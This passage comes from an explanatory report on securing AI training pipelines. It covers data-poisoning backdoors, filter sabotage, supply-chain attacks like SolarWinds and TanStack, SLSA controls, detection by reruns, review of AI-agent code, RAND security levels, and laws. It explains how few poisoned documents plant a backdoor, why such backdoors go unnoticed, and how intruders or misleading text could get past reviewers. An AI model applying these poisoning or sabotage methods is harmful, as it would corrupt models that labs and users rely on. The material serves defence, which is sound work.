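*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) challenges the claim that only the number of altered examples matters. It reports fine-tuning experiments that measured how often small models gave a planted response in German. When there were few altered examples, adding too much clean data weakened the effect. The minimum number needed also seemed to depend on how many examples the model processed at a time. "Near-constant" is therefore a good description of what Souly and colleagues observed, but not a general law.

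Altered data can also make a model worse overall, and here the share does matter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, compared models trained on partly corrupted text with matching clean ones. They measured the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, Δ, and found that it roughly followed the corrupted share of the data, ε:

Δ ≈ C × εᵃ

C and a vary with the model's size and how long it has trained. Halder and colleagues prove that if the model's errors changed smoothly with the share of corrupted data, a would normally equal 2. Halving the share would then cut the damage to a quarter. However, the values of a they measured were not whole numbers. The researchers suggest that this is because some rare examples carry an unusually large amount of information, but they established this mechanism only in a simplified mathematical model.

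The formula helps explain why a backdoor can go unnoticed. Suppose a equals 1 and corrupting 1 per cent of the data raises perplexity by 2 per cent. Corrupting 0.00016 per cent would then raise it by about 0.0003 per cent, far too little to notice. (Halder and colleagues studied much larger shares, so this estimate goes beyond what they measured.) A laboratory therefore can't conclude from a model's good general performance that nobody has altered its data.

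### Removing dangerous text

Filters also affect what a model can do when nobody is attacking it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by removing text related to biological threats from the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. These models knew much less about the subject than models trained on unfiltered data and did no worse on unrelated tasks.

The missing knowledge was also hard to put back. When the researchers fine-tuned the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, the models relearned it far less readily than models protected only by later safety training. This makes filtering attractive for models whose weights might be stolen, because a thief can often undo later safety training with little compute. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so filtering can't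 be the only safeguard.

### What a weakened filter could do

If removing dangerous text from the training data prevents a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge, an intruder who quietly weakens the filter could undo that protection. The laboratory might then release the model believing that it lacked that knowledge. This is an inference from the experiments, none of which tested a sabotaged filter at a working laboratory.

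It is unclear how much text would have to get through. The 250 documents taught models only a simple response to a cue, and teaching a working knowledge of biology probably takes far more. The resistance that O'Brien and colleagues found suggests that a small amount of text would have little effect, although text included throughout training may matter more than text added at the end.

A laboratory would have a fair chance of detecting this kind of sabotage, because the model would reveal the knowledge without a secret cue. If a model that should know little about dangerous biology scores well on a test of it, something has gone wrong with the data. But the test comes after the laboratory has paid for the training, and the surest remedy may be to retrain the model from scratch. Checks on the filtering code can catch the change earlier. These checks matter even more for backdoors, which the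 test would not detect.

There appears to be no public case of an outsider using stolen staff access to alter a frontier model's training data. The closest cases are the intrusions on exposed Ray clusters, in which no data is known to have been altered, and the ByteDance case, which involved an employee rather than an outsider. A laboratory might not disclose such an attack because it hadn't noticed anything wrong with the altered model.

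## Protecting the training pipeline and the data-filtering code

In 2019 and 2020, hackers altered Orion, SolarWinds software that large organisations use to manage their computer networks. They inserted malicious code during the *build*, the step in which a machine turns source code into a finished program. The malicious code was not in the company's source code repository, so engineers could not have found it by reviewing what was stored there.

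SolarWinds dated the first intrusion into its development systems to 4 September 2019, according to Krebs on Security (2021). The attack became public 15 months later, in December 2020. CrowdStrike, a security firm that helped with the investigation, describes in *SUNSPOT* a hidden program on a build server. When the server began building SolarWinds' Orion software, the program replaced one source file with an altered version, then restored the original after the build finished. The hackers added several safeguards to keep the altered build from failing, because SolarWinds' developers would have investigated a failure. The altered updates then went out to customers, but the hackers appear to have selected only a few hundred of them for further malware, SecurityWeek reported.

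Training, like a software build, turns code and other inputs into a finished product, but that product is much harder to inspect. CrowdStrike could translate the finished Orion program back into readable code and compare it with the code the hackers had inserted. Nobody can do this with model weights, and the known methods for finding planted behaviours in large models are unreliable. A laboratory therefore has to check the inputs and each step of training, because it can't count on finding a problem afterwards.

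### Hashes, signed manifests and provenance records

A *cryptographic hash* is a short string that a program calculates from a file. With the widely used SHA-256 method, the hash has 64 characters, however large the file is. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single comma gives a different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. Two machines can therefore confirm that they hold identical copies of a huge dataset by comparing their hashes.

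Checking a file against its original hash only works if that hash is safe. An intruder who can replace a file may also be able to replace the hash stored next to it. A laboratory can guard against this by listing its files and their hashes in a *manifest* and signing it with a private key, so that any change to the manifest invalidates the signature. The private key should be on a separate machine that data jobs can't reach.

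A *provenance record* is a signed statement of which source, builder and inputs produced a file. GitLab's *Reproducible Builds* describes a record that identifies the system that ran the build and lists the inputs and outputs, with a hash for each output. For a filtered dataset, the inputs would be the raw data, the exact version of the filter code, its settings and the machine image.

The system that launches training jobs can check that the data's provenance record names the approved filter code, and refuse to start a job if it doesn't. This check belongs in the launching system rather than the training code, because an intruder who can edit the training code could remove it.

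A record for each dataset provides evidence of what actually happened, which is useful even if a laboratory has set its permissions so that only the official filter can write to the data store. SLSA, a set of guidelines for protecting software from tampering, argues against relying on such permissions because they are almost impossible to get right and keep right. The test account at Microsoft that could reach executives' mailboxes is an example of permissions set wrongly.

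### From raw data to checkpoints

SLSA, a project of an industry body called the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), is designed for software, so a laboratory has to adapt it to training data. But the attacks it describes have close parallels in a training pipeline. In one, a contractor for SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency exchange, added code that redirected money to the contractor. In another, attackers broke into the server that held the source code of PHP, a programming language, and inserted two malicious changes. In a third, attackers used leaked credentials at Codecov, which makes software-testing tools, to upload a malicious file to the place where customers downloaded the company's software.

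An intruder at an AI laboratory might edit the data filter, break into the code repository, interfere with a job while it runs (as attackers did at SolarWinds), or replace the finished dataset.

| Step | What an intruder could do | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | Add or change documents | A hash for each file on arrival; write-once storage |
| Filter code and settings | Let chosen documents through | Protected branch; two-person rule |
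| Filtered data | Replace files during or after filtering | Isolated job; signed manifest |
| Training code | Load different data, or change how the model learns | Two-person rule; isolated build; provenance check before the job starts |
| Checkpoints | Replace a saved model with an altered one | A hash on saving, compared on loading; write-once storage |

*Write-once storage* prevents anyone, even a file's owner, from changing or deleting the file for a set period. It suits raw data, which nobody needs to edit after the download, but it can't help if someone altered a web page before the laboratory downloaded it. The laboratory must also still be able to delete some documents, for example after a court order or a valid request to remove personal data. SLSA's *Source* deals with the same problem for code by allowing deletions from a repository's history only for legal or privacy reasons.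 It recommends that an administrator and a second trusted person start these deletions together.

The filter code belongs on a *protected branch*, a line of development in a repository where the repository enforces the owner's rules. These rules can require approval for every change and forbid anyone from rewriting the history. SLSA requires them to apply continuously. If an administrator switches a rule off for an afternoon and someone adds a change in that time, the organisation can claim the rule's protection only from a new starting point.

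The job that runs the filter should fetch the approved code by its hash, so that it can't pick up an edited copy from an engineer's laptop. It should run on a fresh machine that the laboratory deletes afterwards, so that malware can't persist from one job to the next. Its credentials should expire when it ends and should let it read the raw data and write to one new location. Engineers then don't need permission to write to the filtered data. SolarWinds adopted the same approach after the attack, and its build machines now exist only for a single task, according to the company's *Setting the New Standard in Secure Software Development*.

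Training code, including the part that loads the data, needs the same protection as filter code, because filtering a dataset doesn't help if the training job reads a different one. SLSA recommends relying on a small number of well-protected platforms and checking their output automatically. This is a reason for a laboratory to have one shared system for filtering data and launching large training runs, instead of one for each research team. But an intruder who controls the shared system can reach everything, so its administrators need the strictest login rules and the fewest permissions on other systems.

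*Checkpoints* are copies of the model that a training run saves at intervals so that it can resume after a failure. An intruder who replaced one could alter the model without touching the data or the code. The laboratory should record a hash of each checkpoint when the run saves it, and check the file against that hash whenever someone loads it. Some checkpoint formats also allow a file to run code when a program opens it, so a format that can hold only numbers is safer.

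All these steps should write to a log that the pipeline's staff can't edit. Otherwise, an intruder with a pipeline engineer's account could alter the data and then delete the evidence. SolarWinds signs a record of each build step and stores it in a database that doesn't allow changes. A laboratory can achieve much the same by sending its logs to a system run by the security team, where pipeline engineers can add entries but not remove them.

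Government advice is similar but more general. Three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, jointly issued *AI Data Security* (2025). The cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom also took part, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025). The guidance covers risks from data suppliers, deliberately altered data, and data that gradually stops resembling the real world. Its ten steps include checking that data stays intact in storage and transport, signing trusted revisions, and controlling access, according to ADMIN Magazine's *NSA Releases New Guidance for AI Data Security*.

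The NSA calls these general best practices. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) recommends them to defence companies, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. The principles should be easy for an AI laboratory to accept, but it has to decide for itself what counts as a "trusted revision" of a trillion-word dataset and who may sign it.

### The two-person rule

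The *two-person rule* requires a second authorised person to approve a sensitive action. For code, this usually means one engineer proposes a change and another reviews it. An outsider with one hijacked account can still propose a change to the data filter but can't put it into use.

Under SLSA's version of the rule, approval applies to the final form of a change, so if the author edits it after the review, someone has to review it again. Approval for one branch doesn't carry over to another, so an intruder can't get a change approved for an experiment and then move it into the main pipeline. The repository must also show reviewers clearly what the change would alter.

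The two-person rule depends on the two people being independent, and the second LiteLLM intruder got around it with two stolen staff tokens. A laboratory can make such an attack harder by requiring reviewers to touch a security key for each approval. Malware on a reviewer's laptop might still show one change and submit another, so reviewers should give the most sensitive approvals on a separate device.

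Changes to the two-person rule should also need a second person's approval, so that an intruder who controls one administrator's account can't switch it off. Laboratories also need a way to make urgent repairs when no reviewer is available, but each of these repairs should alert the security team immediately and get a full review the next day.

Careless reviews are probably a more common problem than stolen reviewers' accounts. An engineer who approves dozens of changes a day can't study each one, and a harmful change to a filter may look like routine maintenance. A laboratory can more realistically require slow, careful review for a small part of the code than for all of it. It can list the files that determine what data a model learns from, and require approval for changes to them from one of a few named engineers who know those files well. Other code can go through a quicker review.

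### What the SLSA levels cover

SLSA has separate levels for how an organisation builds its software and how it manages its source code. Version 1.2 added the source code levels in November 2025 (SLSA, 2025).

| Level | What it requires | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Build 1 | A record of how someone built the software | Helps to find mistakes, but is easy to forge |
| Build 2 | A hosted build system that creates and signs the record | Reveals tampering after the build |
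| Build 3 | Builds that can't affect each other or reach the signing key | Protects against tampering during the build |
| Source 1 | A version control system | Identifies each version of the code |
| Source 2 | A complete history that nobody can rewrite | Shows who changed what, and when |
| Source 3 | Rules that the repository enforces continuously | Provides evidence that every change followed the rules |
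| Source 4 | Approval of every change by two trusted people | Makes it harder for one person to insert harmful code |

Build 3 addresses attacks like the one on SolarWinds. SLSA's *Build* describes this level as protection against insiders and stolen credentials, and says it usually requires significant changes to existing build systems. Source 4 is just as important for the filter code, because an intruder in an engineer's account would most easily change the code itself. SLSA offers its levels as a way to measure progress towards NIST's broader Secure Software Development Framework.

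### Why valid provenance didn't stop the TanStack attack

The malicious TanStack packages carried valid provenance records, which StepSecurity described as meeting Build 3, the highest build level. SLSA, the project that defines the levels, confirmed in *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) that the signatures were genuine. The records also correctly named TanStack's repository and its normal release process, but the build system behind them met only Build 2.

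The difference matters because the attacker's code entered during the build. To save time, TanStack's release process reused stored files from earlier jobs, and it shared this store with a less trusted job. The attacker placed malicious code in the store. The release process picked up the code, which then used that process's identity to publish the packages. Build 3 forbids both the shared store and the exposed identity, so SLSA concludes that a true Build 3 system would have prevented this attack. SLSA is defending its own standard, which is a reason for some caution, but its conclusion follows quite directly from the two requirements.

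Even a Build 3 record doesn't show that a file is harmless. If a careless reviewer approves a harmful change to a data filter, the build system will run the altered filter and sign an accurate record of the run. SLSA acknowledges this and notes that higher levels change where trust is placed without removing the need for it. Developers on GitHub can reach Build 3 by all using a shared release procedure, but whoever controls that procedure can then affect every release.

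Training pipelines have the same weakness because they also save intermediate results, such as deduplicated text, so that researchers don't have to repeat compute-heavy steps. Experiments launched from researchers' accounts should not be able to write to the store that the main training run reads. The main run can use its own store, or accept a saved result only if a signed manifest lists its hash.

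TanStack could also have noticed the attack sooner. Both release jobs that published malicious packages were marked as failed. According to SLSA, an alert for packages published by failed jobs would have detected the problem within minutes. A laboratory could set a similar alert for any job that fails or is cancelled but still produces a dataset or checkpoint.

### Finding 250 documents among a billion

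Suppose a laboratory's filter removes 2 per cent of one billion documents, or 20 million. An intruder makes the filter keep 250 documents that it should have removed. In the 2025 experiment, 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor.

- change in the number of removed documents: 250 ÷ 20,000,000 = 0.00125 per cent
- share of documents removed: 1.999975 per cent instead of 2 per cent

A dashboard would show 2.00 per cent in both cases. Adding more decimal places wouldn't help, because the number of removals also varies for innocent reasons. Even if each document independently had a 2 per cent chance of removal, the total would typically vary between batches by about

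√(1,000,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 4,400 documents,

which is almost 18 times the intruder's 250. Real batches vary much more, because the web itself changes.

A laboratory can detect an attacker's change to the filter's decisions by rerunning the filter independently. A second group of machines, with different administrators and credentials, runs the filter using raw data from write-once storage and approved code from the protected branch. Both runs list the decision to keep or remove each document, in the same order, and the laboratory compares the hashes of the two lists. If the filter always gives the same result for the same input, the hashes match unless at least one decision was changed.

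The laboratory can then find the document by splitting both lists in half, comparing the hashes of the halves, and repeating this with the half that differs until one document remains. Thirty rounds are enough for a billion documents, since 2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion. If 250 decisions were altered, the laboratory has to follow more than one branch, but it still needs only a few thousand comparisons. It should compare the finished datasets in the same way, in case someone added documents after the filter ran.

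Software companies already use this method. SolarWinds now builds its software in parallel environments, one of which has no internet connection and is open to only a few engineers. The company can use the parallel builds to detect unexpected changes, according to Computer Weekly. In a company statement published by CIO Influence, SolarWinds also claims to meet or exceed NIST's proposed standards. For open-source software, SLSA recommends *rebuilders*, independent groups that build a program from the same source on their own machines. An intruder in one build system can't affect the others, so a program altered there would differ from the rebuilders' versions.

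A rerun detects tampering that happens after the code is approved and before the data is finished, the stage at which the SolarWinds hackers worked. The two results will still match if reviewers approved a harmful change, if the raw data was already bad, or if both runs used the same infected software package. The rerun machines should therefore get their packages separately where possible, and the rerun can't replace careful review.

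### The cost of a rerun

Simple rules, such as a limit on document length, take very little computation to run. Filters that use a model take more, but still little compared with training. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and scoring text takes about two. If the filter has 100 million parameters and the new model has 100 billion, scoring a token takes about 0.03 per cent of the computation needed to train on it. Even if the raw text is 50 times as large as the training text, rerunning the filter on all of it takes under 2 per cent of the training computation. These figures leave out storage, data transfer and engineers' time, which may cost more than the computation.

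A laboratory can save most of this by rerunning the filter on a random sample of the raw documents. If the sample contains a share *s* of them, the chance that it includes at least one of the 250 is

1 − (1 − *s*)²⁵⁰

| Share of documents in the sample | Number of documents | Chance of including at least one of the 250 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 million | 22% |
| 1% | 10 million | 92% |
| 2% | 20 million | 99.4% |

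These are good odds for a fraction of the work, but they fall if fewer decisions were altered. If only 25 were, a 1 per cent sample would have a 22 per cent chance of including at least one. The laboratory should draw the sample only after the filter has finished, so that nobody can predict it, and should store the recorded decisions where nobody can change them.

Sampling doesn't work for filters that remove duplicates, because whether a document is a duplicate depends on which other documents are in the collection. The laboratory has to repeat that step on the full data. It makes sense to rerun everything for the final dataset of a major model, and use samples for the many smaller datasets that researchers make for experiments.

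### Filters that give different results each time

Comparing hashes works only if two untampered runs of a filter give exactly the same result, and with many filters they don't. When many machines remove duplicates at once, they may keep whichever copy a machine processed first, which can differ between runs. When a model scores documents, the chips may add numbers in a different order each time, which slightly changes the rounding. A document can then score 0.4999 in one run and 0.5001 in the next, on either side of a threshold of 0.5.

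Some of this variation is easy to remove. The program can put the duplicates in a fixed order before choosing which to keep, and the laboratory can use the same software versions and starting values for random numbers in every run. But this may take a lot of work at a company with many old programs. SolarWinds had to change how it compiled its entire product range to get identical results from identical inputs.

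For rounding differences, it helps to separate the scoring from the decision. The first run saves a score for every document, and a second, very simple program applies the threshold to the saved scores. The laboratory then makes two checks:

1. It repeats the scoring and confirms that each new score is within a small margin of the saved one, say 0.001.
2. It repeats the decisions from the saved scores and confirms that they match exactly, by hash.

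In the example, an intruder could pass off a changed result as rounding error only for documents that score within 0.001 of the threshold, which were borderline anyway. A document that the filter scores at 0.93 for dangerous content couldn't get through this way.

Filters that use a language model's written judgement give less consistent results, even on the same document. The laboratory can save every answer, rerun the model on a sample of documents, and have a person review those with clearly conflicting answers. This check is weaker than an exact comparison and takes more staff time, which is a reason to leave the most important decisions, such as removing dangerous biology, to filters that give repeatable results.

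### Thresholds, block lists and test documents

Besides its code, a filter may depend on a threshold from a settings file, a *block list* of websites to exclude, and a small model that scores quality. Changing a threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 can let in millions of documents, and deleting one line from a block list can let in an entire website. Yet engineers often adjust these files without the review a code change would get, because they think of them as data. All of these files belong on the protected branch, under the two-person rule.

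The scoring model is the hardest part to review, because reviewers can't interpret its weights by reading them and an intruder could tamper with its training examples. The laboratory can keep those examples under the same controls as the filter code and independently retrain the model on them. It can also add a few simple rules that don't depend on the model, such as a list of documents that must never pass.

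A reviewer can't judge a change to a filter from the edited lines alone, because a new number in the code doesn't show what effect it will have. The laboratory can run the old and new versions on the same data and show the reviewer which documents they treat differently. If a change described as a speed improvement would let in 250 documents that the old version removed, the reviewer can ask why it affects what gets through. A 1 per cent sample would include only two or three of those documents, so changes to the most sensitive filters justify a comparison on the full data.

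Test documents are a cheap additional check. The laboratory adds documents that the filter must always remove, and stops the pipeline if even one gets through. A separate step then takes out any that passed, so that they don't end up in the training data. Suppose there are 500 of them and they are typical of what the filter should remove. If a fault makes the filter miss one such document in 100, the chance that at least one test document gets through is

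1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3 per cent

But if an intruder exempts only 250 documents out of 20 million, each test document has a 0.00125 per cent chance of being affected, and all 500 test documents together have a 0.6 per cent chance of revealing the change. Test documents are therefore good at catching a broken or broadly weakened filter, but the laboratory needs the rerun and the review to catch a narrow exemption. The test set should also include documents that the filter must keep, because otherwise a filter that removed everything would pass.

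An intruder who knows which documents are used to test the filter could weaken it for all other documents and still pass the test. A team outside the data group should therefore choose the test documents, replace some regularly, and keep the full list out of the repositories that data engineers can read.

### Reviewing changes written by AI agents

AI agents now write and help review code inside laboratories. Delaney and colleagues point out that agents meant to automate AI research will need extensive access to code and training systems, and that the pace of automated work could make it harder for people to oversee. There appears to be little public guidance on reviewing AI-written changes to a training pipeline, so laboratories have to extend the rules they use for people.

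Under SLSA, only a human can be a "trusted person", so an AI agent's approval doesn't count towards the two that a change needs. An organisation may exempt a "trusted robot", such as a program that updates software packages, from review, but only if no one person can influence the robot's identity or code and it acts only in explicitly defined situations. A general coding agent fits this description badly, because it does what one engineer asks, and the text it reads may also influence it.

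The main danger is counting an engineer and their agent as two people, because an intruder who hijacks the engineer's account controls both. The agent should submit its work under its own identity, and two people should review it. If the engineer submits the agent's work under their own name, SLSA's rule requires only one other reviewer. That is acceptable if the engineer has actually read the change, but the laboratory can't easily check this. Two reviewers are worth the extra time for files that determine what a model learns from.

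If agents propose ten times as many changes and the number of reviewers stays the same, reviewers can give each change only a tenth as much attention. The laboratory can forbid agents to edit thresholds, block lists and test documents unless an engineer has opened a request for that specific change. It can also limit the size of each change, so that an agent can't bury an important line among thousands of others, deliberately or by accident.

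An AI reviewer is a useful extra check because it can examine every line of every change. But a model may miss faults in a change it wrote itself, and an intruder could put text in the code to mislead the reviewer. The laboratory should therefore use a different model for the review, and let it block a change or request a closer look but never approve one. Comparing the old and new filters is even more useful here, because it shows reviewers what the change does to the data, so they don't have to rely on the agent's description.

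## Security levels, laboratory commitments and law

No laboratory can apply every control at full strength, so each has to decide which attackers it wants to keep out. RAND's 2024 report on model weights offers a scale for this decision, from SL1 to SL5, that grades systems by the strength of the attacker they can probably withstand.

### How RAND set the levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, and the rest came from government, the security industry, independent AI research and insider-threat research. With their help, RAND sorted attackers into five classes, from amateurs to the most capable states, and listed 38 ways to steal model weights. The experts estimated how likely each class was to succeed with each method against an average technology company.

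RAND then placed each control at the lowest level where it was needed. For example, even weak attackers can trick people into giving up passwords, so multi-factor authentication appears at SL1. Eight of the 38 attack methods were probably feasible only for the two strongest classes of attacker, so controls against them appear only at the higher levels.

The results are informed opinion, not measurements. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the methods, and RAND combined their answers into rough averages. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed strongly about the top two levels. Some thought SL3 would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. RAND describes the levels as a guide, not a standard that companies can comply with.

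| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Staff access | Devices | Insiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Relevant groups of employees; second proof by text message or app | One device per person; updates within two weeks | Basic security training |
| SL2 | Professionals who make moderate or untargeted attempts | Up to the whole development team; security keys for sensitive actions | Weights only on servers; updates within a week | Outside the level's aims |
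| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Restricted interfaces for small groups; a second person approves sensitive code | Critical updates within two days; unapproved USB devices blocked | Background checks for everyone; repeated screening for staff with sensitive access |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups | Every connection to the weights passes through specialised hardware | Stripped-down computers; no phones near the weights | Checks like those for government staff who handle classified material |
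| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | An isolated network, with supervision for everyone who enters | Rigorous routine inspections | Protection for executives and others who handle sensitive material |

(Each level also includes the controls of the levels below it.)

The step from SL2 to SL3 is the most important one for defending against a compromised insider. The security keys required at SL2 don't protect session tokens, and a single stolen token may give an attacker the same access as the whole development team. RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2.

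SL3 assumes that the attacker already has unexpected access. It therefore requires two independent layers of defence, each of which should hold even if the other fails completely. It also allows at most 100 people to run their own code on the weights through an interface that restricts output, 50 to work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 to make copies.

Some SL3 measures work only against real insiders. RAND cites a US Defense Department report which found that in almost 40 per cent of cases where employees were convicted of taking data, people around them had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. But an employee whose account has been hijacked has no reason to behave differently.

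### How much one account could copy

Under SL3, even authorised staff can't simply read the weights. One of RAND's suggested arrangements lets researchers run any code on a secure machine that holds the weights, but limits how much data they can take out. As an example, RAND proposes a limit of one gigabyte per researcher per month, for at most 50 accounts.

Suppose a model takes up 1,000 gigabytes. An intruder with one hijacked account would need 1,000 months, or about 83 years, to copy all of it. However, a thief may not need all of it. A model still works fairly well after someone rounds its weights to a quarter of their usual size or less, and part of a model may be useful on its own. RAND therefore advises laboratories to assume that the useful size is at least ten times smaller than the file. In this example that leaves 100 gigabytes:

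- one account: 100 ÷ 1 = 100 months, or just over eight years
- all 50 accounts: 100 ÷ 50 = 2 months.

The quota protects well against one stolen login but very little against an intruder who controls the account management system. RAND also suggests a limit on total output, such as 1 per cent of the model's size per year. For this model the limit would be 10 gigabytes a year, but 50 researchers using their full quotas would take out 600 gigabytes. The two example limits are compatible only for a much larger model. To keep the total limit for this model, a laboratory would have to cut each researcher's quota to about 17 megabytes a month, which may be too little for some research.

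Some of the experts thought these limits would prevent theft with little disruption, while others thought they would be ineffective and badly harm legitimate work. Either way, such limits protect only large files.

### The work towards SL5

In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that achieving it would probably require help from national security agencies. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, has since begun to work out the details. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), describes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 expert staff, several years and up to $1 billion.

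The group wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives a target of three to six months for switching it on. It also warns that on the current path, SL5 will probably arrive only after AI systems have started to automate AI research. That would be late, because Thiergart and colleagues see the need to protect a laboratory close to that point as a main reason for SL5.

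In the draft design, researchers work on a network with no connection to the outside world, from offices built to standards for handling government secrets. The weights are kept in even more isolated areas, where only tested and signed code runs. An intruder who stole a session token couldn't use it remotely, and would have to get into a secured building or recruit someone who works there.

Much of this takes years to prepare. Chip makers have to design new security features into their products, and a laboratory can't quickly convert an ordinary data centre into a secured building. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the design could also make it infeasible to train one model across several sites, because each isolated area has to be in a single building and large transfers between areas have to travel on encrypted physical media.

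Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* puts the cost of full-scale SL5 facilities at "tens of billions" of dollars, which appears to be the only published estimate. It gives no breakdown, so the figure is useful only as an order of magnitude. Nevo proposes that the US government own the facilities and, before building them, test the design in small pilot facilities that run finished models but don't train new ones.

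RAND's levels concern the theft of weights, but the SL5 draft also covers tampering. It requires a laboratory to isolate all outside data until it has passed automated checks and human review. Thiergart and colleagues admit that no known method reliably detects well-hidden attacks in data. Human review won't reliably catch them in web text either, since reviewers could check only samples.

The draft's strictest rule about code applies to systems that use the weights directly. A data filter doesn't need the weights, so a laboratory could run it on systems the rule doesn't cover. A laboratory would be sensible to require tested and signed code for the filter too, along with the pipeline controls described earlier.

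According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, existing data centre standards also don't sufficiently cover access to checkpoints or protection against tampering with them. The foundation adds that ordinary monitoring may not be feasible at the speed at which AI systems move data.

SL3 may soon get its own standard. The agenda for a July 2026 workshop on AI data centre security listed talks on a RAND standard for SL3 and on the SL5 draft (NIST, 2026). An SL3 standard would be more immediately useful to most laboratories, because it deals with stolen accounts and doesn't require a new kind of building.

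### What laboratories say they protect against

Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These documents describe how a company plans to manage the risks of more capable models, usually including theft. Most such measures are voluntary.

Laboratories don't publish which security level they have reached. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Lisa Thiergart of the SL5 Task Force estimated that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. This is a guess, though better informed than most because she works with laboratory security staff. If she is right, many laboratories have not yet fully reached SL3, which is designed to defend against insiders and hijacked accounts.

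Nevo criticises the 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's frameworks. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. OpenAI, he writes, committed to no concrete security measures, even for models that could make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. OpenAI's framework did describe types of controls, such as access management and several layers of defence. His criticism is fairer if it means that OpenAI didn't specify a level of attacker it would defend against, which outsiders could have used to hold it to account.

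The other frameworks of that year also had important limits:

- Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, as revised in May 2025, aimed its security standard for more dangerous models at criminals and other non-state attackers. It excluded sophisticated insiders, and state groups that target the company specifically.
- xAI aimed to prevent a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical information about its models.
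- Meta promised that only a small number of experts would have access to models in its highest risk class. It promised to prevent theft as far as this was technically feasible and commercially practicable.

Companies revise these documents often, so the 2025 wording may not match their current commitments, but it shows which exclusions to look for in newer versions.

Anthropic's 2025 standard covers a criminal who steals an employee's login, but not a state group that targets the company and does the same. It would exclude Midnight Blizzard, the Russian group that got into Microsoft's email. Anthropic doesn't claim that its defences are sufficient against such a group, though some still help, since a security key works against any phisher.

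A narrow security claim can be more honest than a broad one. Few security experts would believe a laboratory that claimed to withstand every state, given RAND's view that nobody can yet reach SL5. But outsiders might not notice what a narrow claim excludes. Someone who reads only that a laboratory has met its security standard could easily conclude that its models are safe from espionage.

These commitments also focus on the theft of weights and barely address altered training data or filter code. A laboratory could keep all of them even if one engineer's account were enough to change what its next model learns.

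### What the law requires

Several laws now include security duties for developers of the most capable models.

| Law or code | Security duty | Start | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and their physical infrastructure | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | The European Commission, through its AI Office |
| EU code of practice | Signatories define which attackers they must withstand, including insiders, and protect their models accordingly | Published in July 2025 | The AI Office |
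| California's SB 53 | Large developers publish and follow a framework that covers the security of unreleased weights | January 2026 | The state attorney general, who can seek penalties |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 | A state oversight office; the attorney general can sue |

The EU rules go furthest on security. The AI Act requires only an "adequate" level of security, and the code of practice explains what that means. Companies don't have to sign the code, but those that don't must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

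The code lets each company define its own security goal, so long as the goal covers outside attackers who don't work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects. This flexibility suits companies whose models differ widely in capability, but a company could satisfy the code on paper by defining its expected attackers too narrowly. Preventing this depends largely on whether the AI Office has enough technical staff to challenge a company's choice.

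California's law relies mainly on public disclosure. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company. Nobody has to approve the framework in advance, and the developer can choose a weak standard. If it doesn't follow what it published, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

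The laws also differ in which break-ins a company has to report. In California, unauthorised access to model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. The intrusion into OpenAI's staff forum in 2023 and the infected devices in May 2026 would not meet this definition. The EU code is stricter and asks signatories to report within five days a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, such as the theft of its weights. It might still not cover an intruder who copied only research notes.

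These texts address tampering, but less than theft. California's mention of "modification" covers someone who edits the weights directly, but it is much less clear whether it covers someone who edits the data filter so that the laboratory itself trains the altered weights. The EU code's security commitment lists the dangers as unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft. A regulator could reasonably treat the use of an engineer's hijacked account as unauthorised access, but neither text requires a company to verify its filtered data. Lawmakers could close this gap by requiring companies to protect the code and data that determine what a model learns, as well as the finished weights.

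### Stricter compartments

A laboratory can divide its work into compartments, so that each employee can open only the material for their own projects. RAND's experts disagreed about this more than about most measures. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless access is limited to a few dozen people or fewer, while others thought such a limit unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

The case for compartments is mainly arithmetic. Suppose again that each employee has a 2 per cent chance of falling for a phishing message, independently of the others. The chance that an attacker catches at least one person with access depends on how many people have it:

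| People with access | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| 200 | 98% |
| 50 | 64% |
| 20 | 33% |

An attacker who knew the names of the 20 would write better messages to them, so the real chance would probably be higher than 33 per cent. But the laboratory can protect 20 people much better than 200, for example by giving them separate laptops for sensitive work. Compartments also limit the damage after a successful attack. The researchers who reached OpenAI's Monorepo needed only one employee's connected account.

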